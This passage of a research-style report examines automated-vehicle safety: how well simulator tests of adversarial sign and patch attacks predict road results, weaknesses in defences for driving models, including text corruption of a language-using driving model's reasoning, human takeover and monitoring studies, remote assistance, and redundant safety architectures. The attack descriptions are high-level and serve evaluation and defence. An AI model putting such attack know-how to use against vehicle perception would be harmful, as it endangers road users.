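There is little evidence that simulator tests can replace road tests. Shen and colleagues compared 20 real drives past a ShapeShifter sign with simulated ones and found an average correlation of 0.75 between the detection results, which accounts for a little over half of the variation. Detectors generally improve as a car approaches a sign, both in simulators and on roads, so some of the agreement would probably appear with any sign. The comparison also covered only one attack, and it measured detection, not whether the car stopped.

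The small number of runs also limits the conclusions. An attack that caused no violation in 30 simulated runs could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. Each combination on the commercial cars had three runs, and an attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three about a third of the time. The PASS tests and both studies led by Wang also share several authors at the University of California, Irvine, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

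Academic experiments are unrealistic in some ways that favour the attacker and others that favour the car. As in the earlier tests on image classifiers, the attacker often has more knowledge and control than someone at the roadside would. But most of the attacks were not designed against the car they were tested on, and a determined attacker could buy that car and practise on it. A low success rate for attacks designed against other systems is therefore weak evidence that such an attacker would fail.

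Simulations are most convincing when they reveal a mechanism, such as how a tracker keeps following an object through missed detections, or how braking distance determines which missed detections matter. Engineers can look for the same mechanism in a real car. Simulations are much less useful for estimating how often an attack would succeed on the road, and research so far has not produced a good estimate.

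### Defences that look better than they are

Tests of individual components can overstate how well a defence works as easily as they overstate the danger of an attack. A car may still crash even if its defence cleans up most frames. Of the eight defence papers in the 2022 review, only three tried adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. One of those three only applied existing attack methods to the new defence.

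Sahu and colleagues developed an attack detector called AD², which compares the views from three cameras at two successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but the test attacks were of the same three kinds as those in its training data. Another method, trained only on normal images, could detect the blurring attack but barely detected the other two, which suggests that unfamiliar attacks would be much harder to detect. Sahu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, arguing that such an attack would need impractically precise sound or radio signals.

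A perfect score on a test of this size also does not rule out many false alarms. The detector made no errors on the 1,780 clean samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 600, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 samples per second. If each one made the car stop, the defence would itself be a hazard. Sahu and colleagues left the car's response to an alarm for future work, so their results do not show whether the detector would have prevented any of the collisions.

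Teymoorianfard and colleagues tried a filter that puts the text into lower case, removes stray symbols and corrects misspelt words. It cut the success rate of attacks on Alpamayo 1's reasoning as a whole from 84% to 43%. This is a useful result for such a simple filter, but it comes from the recorded-data test, and they did not test corruptions designed to survive the filter.

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate defence for driving models that use language. It covers suspicious patches in an image with grey, and if the whole image seems altered, it adds corrective words to the model's instructions. The paper reports an overall improvement of 4.89%. That number equals the sum of two average gains, 1.06 points against changes to the whole image and 3.83 points against patches, which come from different tests with different scoring. The model scored 45.03 without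 attack or defence, 40.86 under the strongest whole-image attack, and 41.74 under the same attack with the defence, which recovered about a fifth of the loss.

Despite that small average gain, the defended model's score on traffic light questions fell from 59.03 to 54.77 under the same attack, while its scores on weather and time of day improved. The average weights these questions equally, although a wrong answer about a traffic light matters far more for driving than one about the weather. Peng and colleagues scored only answers to questions and did not test the defence while a real or simulated car was driving.

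A driving test of such a defence would run the same routes with and without it, both under attack and in normal traffic, and count needless stops as well as collisions. The attacker would have to know about the defence, the tracker and the braking distance. Wang, Luo and colleagues showed how much the tracker and braking distance can matter. When they redesigned an attack to account for the whole car, it went from never making the car run a stop sign to doing so in every run at 35 mph.

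## What experiments show about human supervision

Many of the defences described so far rely on a person when they fail. The braking prototype SMIRK may give the driver less than four seconds to take over, and a driverless taxi that gets stuck may call a remote assistant. These fall-backs protect people only if the driver or assistant can do what is needed in the time available, which researchers have studied in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads.

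### What a supervisor needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by its results: it is effective if harm becomes rarer and less severe. The conditions they describe come down to five needs for a car's supervisor:

- information about what the car has detected and what it is about to do
- enough time to act
- the skill to recognise an error and correct it
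- the authority, and working controls, to override the system
- a workload that leaves enough attention for the task

One missing condition can make the others useless. For example, a well-trained assistant with a clear view of the road cannot help if the car does not accept the assistant's command.

Noticing an error that the system has missed, as supervisors must at Level 2, is harder than responding to a request to take over, as at Level 3.

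### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned it into two conditions that can also apply to cars. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for such control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may have neither the information nor the options to do anything else.

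The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so failed when shown a husky in the snow. A pedestrian detector that had learned to rely on the stripes of a crossing would fail in the same way when someone crossed elsewhere. The relevant reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers, not only the driver's, so a car could meet this condition while everyone inside is asleep.

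The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. With an automated car, responsibility may trace back to a designer instead. Users should check that the system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check possible.

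In *Automated Vehicles*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) apply both conditions to road traffic. For example, if a car's sensors work poorly in low light, its designers can act on the reason "do not harm people" by restricting its operational design domain to daylight. Responsibility for the car's behaviour might trace to a passenger, an employee in a control centre or a designer.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is more useful for identifying who should have control than for measuring how much they have. It leaves open how reliably a system must respond to human reasons, and people can disagree about whose reasons count, such as a hurried passenger's or a pedestrian's. But experiments can test part of the tracing condition by showing whether drivers understand what their car will do and can act on that understanding.

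### How long drivers take to respond

Takeover time is the interval between a request to intervene, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover times in the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

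Drivers take over more slowly when the situation is less urgent, averaging 2.25 seconds in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers use the spare time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover does not always mean that the driver could not have responded faster. Even 2.25 seconds is too long to avoid the pedestrian in the earlier example, who is 30 metres away, because a car at 50 km/h covers 31 metres in that time.

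Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which makes it easier to identify causes.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Traffic nearby, compared with none | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
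| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible requests each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently. They also think engineers should concentrate on giving drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, because new kinds of alert may bring only small gains.

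Averages are a poor guide to how much time drivers need. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 42% would take longer than the average, one in 20 more than 7.8 seconds, and one in 100 more than 10 seconds. To give a driver 10 seconds at 108 km/h, a car would have to detect its own problem 300 metres ahead. The published averages may also be too low because they leave out participants who never responded.

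Liang and colleagues conclude from their review of 100 articles that no fixed warning time suits every driver. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. The buffer should not be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. This approach is sensible when the need for help is predictable, such as before a motorway exit, but it does not help with a hazard that the car detects three seconds away, however well it predicts the driver's response.

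### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

Drivers can have their hands back on the wheel before they understand what is happening. Liang and colleagues write that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

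Even a deliberate input can be a bad one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration and braking, less stable lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. A dangerous situation can cause both a quick response and a crash, so this link does not prove that responding quickly causes crashes. The review also associates urgent requests with takeover times that are 37% longer, while Zhang and colleagues found shorter times for urgent requests. The two may have defined urgency differently, but their disagreement is a reason not to base a safety argument on a single pooled figure.

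In two of the track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a car that seemed to drive itself but had a safety driver in the back seat to control it. For 30 minutes it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. That vehicle then swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about 60 metres ahead. The participants' car neither braked nor warned them, and they had about three seconds to act. Although the researchers had told them beforehand about the system's limits and instructed them to intervene whenever necessary, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

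Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues analysed the videos of these drives in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). Thirty participants had been required to keep their hands on the wheel and 46 had not. The study found no difference in how the two groups responded, but the groups were small, so a modest effect is still possible. Some of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel. In interviews after the drive, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

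Pipkorn and colleagues also found that only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. However, they asked about trust after the emergency, so the experience may have affected the answers. The evidence about drivers' expectations is stronger, because the researchers had told them about the limits before the drive. Half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced them more than the instructions did. For the tracing condition, a manual or a training session is therefore weak evidence that a driver understands the car.

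### Attention under reliable automation

Supervision also gets worse with time. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants watched for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also found the task demanding and stressful. Rice Magazine describes a similar experiment in which participants had to pick out vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions. Their accuracy was about 88% at best in the first 10 minutes, and it fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes.

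McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, attribute this decline partly to underload, meaning that a driver on a monotonous road has too little to do to stay alert. Participants also felt stressed, which is consistent with this explanation because concentrating on an uneventful scene is tiring. Hazards are much rarer on real roads than in these experiments, which probably makes them harder to notice, but real drivers have a stronger reason to keep looking.

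The decline matters because it can cancel out improvements in the automation. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them, leaving one uncaught error every 100,000 miles. Developers then improve the system to one error every 10,000 miles, but the driver becomes less attentive and catches only 90%. There is still one uncaught error every 100,000 miles. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why developers cannot assume that drivers will supervise a more reliable version as well as they supervised an early one.

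### Driver monitoring

A car can monitor its driver and remind them to pay attention when they seem distracted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on two trials on public roads, each lasting a month. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes the first, in which 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted.

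Software updates during the trial divided the volunteers into three groups. The first two became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group had improved attention reminders, but from the beginning it was distracted for more than 30% of the time it drove with the system on. The researchers had also recruited this group differently, choosing people who drove a lot on highways, so the result does not prove that the new reminders failed. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier trial of the Volvo system, in which drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

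*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports the second trial, in which 14 people with no experience of partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. The car measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. If the force was too low, the car displayed a message, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

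The drivers covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these, the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Sixteen warnings ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. Between the first and the fourth week, the rate of first warnings rose by 26%, while the rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64%. The videos showed that drivers were spending more time looking away and doing other things, because they had learned how long they could do so before the car reacted. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would have mistaken this change for a large improvement.

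Mueller and colleagues find it encouraging that drivers adapt to the rules a car enforces, because stricter rules could produce better habits. A camera that follows the driver's eyes would avoid some of the needless warnings and would be harder to satisfy with a nudge of the wheel. But it would not detect whether a driver who is looking at an obstacle expects the car to brake for it, and no monitoring system on the market can. Victor and colleagues found this problem in experiments where reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

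Another approach is to keep the driver involved in the driving. Some Level 2 systems let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This is promising, but the survey only asked people what they would do.

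Designers can also give drivers more information. In *Information vs situation* (2025), an online study with 206 people, the amount of information on a car's display affected how much participants trusted the car and how comfortable they felt. The study did not test whether they could supervise it. In an earlier simulator experiment, which the paper summarises, people drove most safely when the car announced both what it was doing and why, but these messages also gave them more negative feelings. A car maker that chose its display by customer satisfaction might therefore choose a less safe one.

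### From simulators to roads

Researchers use simulators because they cannot expose people to serious danger on real roads (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021, *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*). Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car. Knowing that they cannot be hurt may make participants slower to respond, while expecting something to happen makes them faster. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), participants practised before a series of trials in which speech or other sounds told them to take over. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond about one second faster the second time they are asked to take over, so such a series may underestimate how long an unprepared driver would need.

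From 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. The manufacturers' figures may come largely from test drivers, whose job is to watch for failures, so they do not show that ordinary drivers are faster on real roads.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides much broader evidence from roads. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recorded takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 systems and selected 6,206 in which the driver was only keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. Many of these drivers were responding to the road, so the standard simulator measure, which starts with a request,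 does not describe what they did.

Taking over did not end the danger immediately. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the gap was still closing when the system switched off, and in 78.5% of these the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The cars were already approaching each other, so this does not show that the drivers made things worse. But a car that withdrew all support at the driver's first touch would do so just before the most dangerous moment. Wang and Zhou recommend that safety systems continue to assess the danger after the handover.

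Their recordings include only drivers who took over, so they cannot show how often drivers fail to take over. Many of the recordings also came from volunteers who use open-source driving software and may be unusually interested in how their car behaves.

Simulator results are more reliable for comparisons than for absolute times. They support the conclusion that holding a phone delays a takeover, and the growth of distraction in the month-long road trials fits the loss of attention in 40-minute simulations. However, the meta-analysis's average takeover time of 2.72 seconds does not justify designing a car that allows three. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe warning time, because crashes depend on the slowest responses, not the average.

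### Supervising from a distance

A remote supervisor has most of the same problems as a driver, plus a delay and a narrower view. How serious these problems are depends on whether the person is driving the vehicle remotely or, as in remote assistance, only advising it.

Suppose a remote driver is responsible for a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Sending the video and returning the command together take 0.3 seconds, and the driver needs 2 seconds to understand the scene and decide to brake. The car travels 15 × (0.3 + 2) = 34.5 metres before it begins to slow down, so it would reach a pedestrian 30 metres ahead without having braked. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 19 metres, so the car stops after about 53 metres.

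The connection accounts for only 4.5 of the 34.5 metres. A perfect network would leave the other 30, while an assistant who decided in one second would save 15. Speed matters most, because at 5 m/s the car travels only 11.5 metres during the same delay and decision, and stops after less than 14. Remote driving is therefore much easier to justify for moving a stranded vehicle to the kerb than for driving in normal traffic.

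These distances understate how much network delay disrupts steering. A remote driver who corrects a drift sees the result 0.3 seconds late, may keep turning after the car has straightened, and then has to correct the other way. The delay also varies. If the connection freezes for one second, a car at 15 m/s travels another 15 metres while the driver looks at an old image. The car itself must detect the freeze and stop safely.

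Remote assistance avoids much of the problem because the car can wait. Calvert and colleagues give the example of an automated car that cannot pass some double-parked vehicles without crossing a solid line. Its safety settings forbid this, so it stops, and a traffic control centre gives it permission to cross. The stationary car travels no distance during a decision that takes 2.3 seconds, but an oncoming car at 15 m/s travels 34.5 metres, so what the assistant saw when making the decision is out of date. The permission should only allow the car to cross the line, and the car should still check for traffic before it moves.

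A remote assistant also sees the scene only from the moment the request arrives, and has to work out from the cameras what someone in the car may have noticed a minute earlier, such as a police officer directing traffic. The takeover experiments measured people inside the car, so an assistant who first has to learn about a new street would probably take longer than they did.

The number of vehicles per assistant determines how long a car waits for help. Suppose each car asks for help once every two hours and each request takes two minutes on average. If requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait for a given number of vehicles.

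| Cars per assistant | Share of time spent on requests | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 24 seconds |
| 20 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 40 | 67% | 4 minutes |

Doubling the number of cars per assistant from 20 to 40 makes the average wait four times as long. An assistant with 40 cars is still free for a third of the shift, so a manager looking only at workload might think the assistant could handle more.

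The formula assumes that requests are independent, but they can share a common cause, as sensor failures can. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights in a district and all 20 of an assistant's cars asked for help at once, the last would wait 38 minutes. An operator therefore has to plan for the worst hour, by calling in more staff or by designing the cars to wait somewhere harmless. Very few requests are also a problem, because the drivers in the simulators lost attention during long quiet periods.

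### Protection or blame

The test-track experiments give good reason to keep a human supervisor. The automation would have hit the obstacle in all 76 drives, but 55 drivers avoided it. Wang and Zhou's recordings also show drivers acting before their systems disengaged, often without any request. People can recognise a police officer's gesture or an empty bag, and when a car has stopped safely they have time to act on what they see. Human supervision is imperfect, but a Level 2 car would be far more dangerous without it.

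The objection is that a company can use the supervisor to avoid responsibility for its design. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A driver with three seconds to notice that a normally reliable car will not brake is close to that position, and so is a remote driver whose command arrives after the collision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider it unfair to hold people legally responsible when they lacked the necessary knowledge, capacity or opportunity, and expect courts to find such responsibility hard to enforce.

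Their tracing condition helps separate the cases. The driver who learned the timing of the reminders to use a phone resembles the drunk driver, because both were unable to respond as a result of an earlier free choice. A driver who watched the road for half an hour and wrongly expected the car to stop made no such choice. Much of the responsibility then traces back to the designers, whose car drove well enough to create that expectation and gave no warning when it was wrong. They could have known about the problem, since Volvo's own researchers published the experiment in 2018.

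Supervision can reduce risk without shifting blame if companies claim no more for it than the experiments support. For a hazard a few seconds away, they should assume that the person will sometimes fail and show that the car is acceptably safe even when that happens. Where the car can stop and wait, they can give the person a larger role, but they must provide enough staff. If a car blocks an ambulance because its assistant is busy with three other cars, investigators should trace the failure to the decision that set the number of cars per assistant.

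## How whole-vehicle safety architectures compare

If a developer cannot count on a person to catch an error in time, the vehicle has to detect and respond to it by itself. Its safety architecture determines which parts do this, what information they use, and which part has final control over the brakes and steering.

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of why supervised test cars had disengaged their automation. Inadequate design accounted for 69% of the disengagements and faults for 14%. Backup computers help mainly with faults, so an architecture also needs parts that work differently from one another.

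### Stopping is not always safe

A fail-safe machine becomes harmless when it fails. Cruise control, for example, can switch off and leave the driver to carry on. A driverless car at speed has to be fail-operational, able to keep driving safely after a part fails, at least until it reaches a safe stop. *Safety for Automated Driving* (2019), a set of slides from the Bavarian business association vbw, uses "fail degraded" for a system that stays safe for a specified time until the car reaches a minimal risk condition.

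How long a backup must keep the car driving depends on the road. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that stopping in a highway lane or on a railway crossing is generally not safe enough. If a lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 200 of them will approach a stopped car within ten minutes, and each has to brake or swerve. If the nearest emergency bay is 1 kilometre ahead, a car that slows to 10 m/s needs 100 seconds to reach it, and it must be able to perceive the road, steer and brake throughout. A backup that can only brake is therefore much better suited to a slow shuttle than to a car on a highway.

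*E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, by TTTech Auto, an Austrian company that sells safety technology to car makers, proposes that a Level 4 system should fail no more than about once in 100 million hours. The company notes that individual computers and programs fail far more often than that, so the car needs redundancy. Suppose a main channel and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the backup has to work for 100 seconds after the main channel fails. If the failures are independent, the car loses both about once in 360 billion hours of driving. If 1% of the main channel's failures also disable the backup, the car loses both once in 10 million hours, ten times as often as the proposed limit allows.

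### From the sensors to the remote staff

An architecture for the whole vehicle has to cover at least the following layers.

| Layer | Hazard it handles | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse sensors | Conditions that defeat one kind of sensor, such as low sun in a camera | Sensors that fail in different conditions |
| Plausibility checks | Readings that contradict each other, the map or the laws of motion | An independent reference and well-chosen thresholds |
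| Main planner | Ordinary traffic | A correct picture of the road |
| Safety checker | Dangerous commands from the planner | Its own picture of the road and sound assumptions about other road users |
| Backup channel | A failed main computer or a rejected plan | Separate sensors, computer and power, and knowledge of where the car can stop |
| Duplicated power, brakes and steering | A broken battery, cable, pump or motor | Physical separation |
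| Protected networks and updates | Intruders and altered software | Secret keys, intrusion detection and careful release of updates |
| Event recording | A repeat of a failure that nobody understood | Backup power and synchronised clocks |
| Link to passengers | Illness, confusion or a danger that the sensors miss | Clear displays and working controls |
| Link to remote staff | Situations the car cannot resolve | A mobile network and enough trained people |

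Developers can combine the readings from all of a vehicle's sensors into one picture, which is usually more accurate, or keep separate pictures so that one can replace or check another. Mobileye keeps them separate, with one perception subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses lidar and radar. Each subsystem also uses different methods for the same task. For example, software can recognise a vehicle by its appearance in one camera or locate it by triangulation from several.

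Mobileye says that the probability of missing an important object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. This is true only if the subsystems fail independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by researchers at the same company, analyzes a three-way vote without assuming independence. The probability that a majority errs is at most 3cp², where p is each subsystem's error rate and c is the allowance for joint failures described earlier. If p is one in 10,000, the limit is 3 errors in 100 million cases when c is 1 and 3 in a million when c is 100.

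BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system, combines both approaches. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, its main channel plans using fused data from all the sensors. The car also calculates a separate safety limit from each sensor channel, and switches to a fallback trajectory if it violates two or more of these limits. A phantom obstacle in one sensor therefore cannot trigger the fallback, but neither can a real obstacle that only one sensor detects and the main channel overlooks.

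The brakes and steering need duplicates because a moving car cannot do without them. The drive unit needs no duplicate because the car can still coast, steer and brake if it fails. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a BMW design with two channels that can each drive the car. The fallback channel has its own sensors, driving-strategy computer and vehicle control.

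The backup must also be isolated from attacks on the main module. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a detector watches the main module for faults and intrusions, and a trusted fallback takes over when the detector raises an alarm. If the detector misses an attack, the compromised module stays in control. The fallback is also of little use if the intruder can reach it through the same network. Similarly, a faulty update with a valid signature can disable both the main module and the fallback if the operator installs it on both at once.

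The event recorder should store rejected commands as well as crashes. Each command the checker blocks is evidence of a planning error or a false alarm, and developers can study it before anyone gets hurt.

### Four ways to respond to a fault

The Autonomous, an industry network that TTTech Auto started in 2019, compared published designs in a 2023 report, which Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarises. The working group considered designs with a single channel, equal channels, and channels that have different roles. It judged each design on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity, and safety when nothing is broken. It found that designs combining a main planner, a checker and a separate fallback were the most suitable.

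A single-channel design has one chain from the sensors to the brakes. If an essential part of that chain fails, nothing else can drive the car, so the design is unsuitable for most Level 4 uses.

Adding a safety checker to this chain protects against bad planning. Hanselaar and colleagues place the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model and NVIDIA's similar Safety Force Field in this group. Both use the planner's picture of the road, so they cannot react to a pedestrian who is missing from it. Neither has a second planner to take over if the main one keeps proposing dangerous paths.

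A design by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, which TTTech Auto recommends, gives the checker its own picture of the road and adds a backup. The main planner and the backup both produce commands continuously, and the checker tests both sets. A decision unit passes on the main planner's command if the checker has approved it, and the backup's otherwise. The decision unit exists in two copies and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The design is meant to keep the car safe if only one of the main planner, backup and checker fails, however it fails, even if it sends nonsense.

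Three equal channels can instead vote. They use different software, so their outputs are never identical, and the voter has to accept any two that are similar enough. Voting on driving plans is harder than voting on sensor readings. If a box is lying in the road, one channel might plan to pass it on the left, another to pass it on the right, and the third to stop. All three plans may be safe, but no two agree, and averaging the left and right paths would steer the vehicle into the box.

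*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models Kopetz's design, three-channel voting and two other designs for a Level 4 motorway system. One of those two, which this report calls the double-gate design, has separate checkers for the main planner and the backup. The other, AD-EYE, has a supervisor that sets operating limits for the main channel, but nothing checks the backup's commands. The table shows how each design responds when one part goes silent.

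| Design | Main channel | Checker | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopetz's design | Backup brings the car to a stop | Car carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre | Main planner brings the car to a stop |
| Double-gate design | Backup brings the car to a stop | If it is the main planner's checker, backup brings the car to a stop | Car drives on |
| AD-EYE | Backup brings the car to a stop | Car carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre | Main channel brings the car to a stop |
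| Voting | The other two channels drive on | No separate checker | No separate backup |

The stored manoeuvre, such as steady braking along a path the car calculated earlier, is a last resort. It cannot respond to anything new on the road. Drago and colleagues assumed it succeeds 85% of the time.

The comparison assumed that each complex part, such as a planner or checker, fails once per 100,000 hours, and that 30% of failed parts produce wrong outputs instead of going silent. Over 35,000 hours, the double-gate design was safest overall. Voting kept the car running longest when correct channels rarely disagreed. When they disagreed once in 10,000 hours, voting did worst on both safety and keeping the car running, because of the stored manoeuvre. If each disagreement triggers that manoeuvre and 15% of the attempts fail, disagreement alone causes a dangerous outcome about once in 67,000 hours.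 TTTech Auto's proposed limit is about 1,500 times stricter.

In the model, designs that keep driving after a failure became less safe over time because a second failure could follow. In the very long run, AD-EYE and Kopetz's design were the most likely to end in a safe stop. The model includes no repairs, but a taxi that loses one of three voting channels could finish its day and then be repaired. At the assumed failure rate, the chance that either remaining channel fails is about 0.02% over 10 hours and about 10% over 5,000 hours. For a well-maintained fleet, driving on for a short time may therefore be safer than the long-run results suggest.

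When Drago and colleagues made wrong outputs more common and missing outputs rarer, AD-EYE kept the car running longer, partly because a faulty backup could go unnoticed. This is dangerous because the fault would show up only when the car needed the backup. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the backup regularly and checking its commands even when it is not in control.

The rankings are more useful than the numbers, which come from assumptions rather than measurements on cars. The study is also not independent of The Autonomous, because two of the five researchers work for TTTech Auto and the working group agreed guidelines for the parameter values. Still, the double-gate design was safer over the period modelled than the design the company recommends.

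### When the checker shares the planner's blind spot

Drago and colleagues gave every failure a constant rate, so their model leaves out scenes in which low sun or an odd-looking obstacle causes several channels to fail together. Hanselaar and colleagues simulated such errors in six designs, using ten types of test at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. In some runs the error affected only the main channel, and in others it also affected the channel meant to check the main one. The table shows the results for a missed pedestrian or vehicle, and for a phantom pedestrian seen only by the second channel.

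| Design | Collisions, error in main channel only | Collisions, same error in both | Trips completed, error in main channel only | Peak braking for the phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 100% | 0% | Not affected |
| Planner, separate checker and emergency braking | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8 m/s² |
| Planner that avoids whatever either perception system reports | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 m/s² |
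| Planner with two separate checkers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 8 m/s² |
| Two complete driving channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.2 m/s² |
| Three complete driving channels | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.2 m/s² |

The separate checker prevented every collision when its own perception was correct, but none when it missed the same object as the main system. When both systems made the same wrong prediction about a merging vehicle, 72% of runs ended in a collision. No design with a checker had a collision when both planners proposed a dangerous path but both perception systems were correct. A checker therefore protects well against bad planning, but its protection against bad perception depends on how much its perception differs from the main system's.

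The designs with three perception systems avoided the collisions because Hanselaar and colleagues left the third system unaffected by the error. The simulation shows that a third channel can prevent collisions if it does not share the error, but it cannot show how often a real one would share it. Hanselaar and colleagues also know of no method for measuring how different two channels are or how much their unknown weaknesses overlap.

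The two- and three-channel designs at the bottom of the table are their own proposal, the Safety Shell. Each channel can continue the trip, so a problem in one doesn't have to lead to emergency braking. The software checks every planned path against every channel's picture of the road and calculates how long the car can follow each path before only an emergency manoeuvre could prevent harm.

In one test, the preferred channel misplaced a pedestrian who was about to cross. The second channel located the pedestrian correctly, and the software calculated that the car had 1.6 seconds before it would need emergency braking. The threshold for switching to the second channel was 1.5 seconds, so the software waited a tenth of a second. The preferred channel had still not corrected its plan, so the software switched, and the car continued safely. If no channel has a safe path and 0.4 seconds or less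 remain, the car starts emergency braking.

The wait avoids needless switches but leaves less time for gentle braking. At 20 m/s, a car needs 57 metres to stop at 3.5 m/s² and 25 metres at 8 m/s², so braking at the gentler rate has to start 32 metres, or 1.6 seconds, earlier. If a developer sets the threshold much lower, there will be fewer interruptions, but they will be harsher.

### A place for every person

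None of the four designs that Drago and colleagues modelled includes a person. A developer has to add people without making the car's safety depend on a person responding quickly. The time limits below are illustrative, and each developer would have to justify its own limits with tests.

| Person | Authority | Time limit | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | End the trip, change the route, ask for gentler driving | None for a request; 20 seconds if the car asks whether the passenger needs help | The car alerts remote staff |
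| Level 3 user | Take over the driving | 10 seconds after a request | The car makes its own safe stop |
| Remote assistant | Approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes | 60 seconds to answer; approval expires after 5 seconds | The car stays where it is, or moves to a better stopping place if it is blocking traffic |
| Remote driver | Steer and brake at low speed | 0.5 seconds without a working connection | The car brakes to a stop |
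| Police officer or firefighter | Stop the car or have it moved | Immediate for a stop; 30 seconds for remote staff to respond | The car moves aside if its own checker finds a clear path, and otherwise stays stopped |
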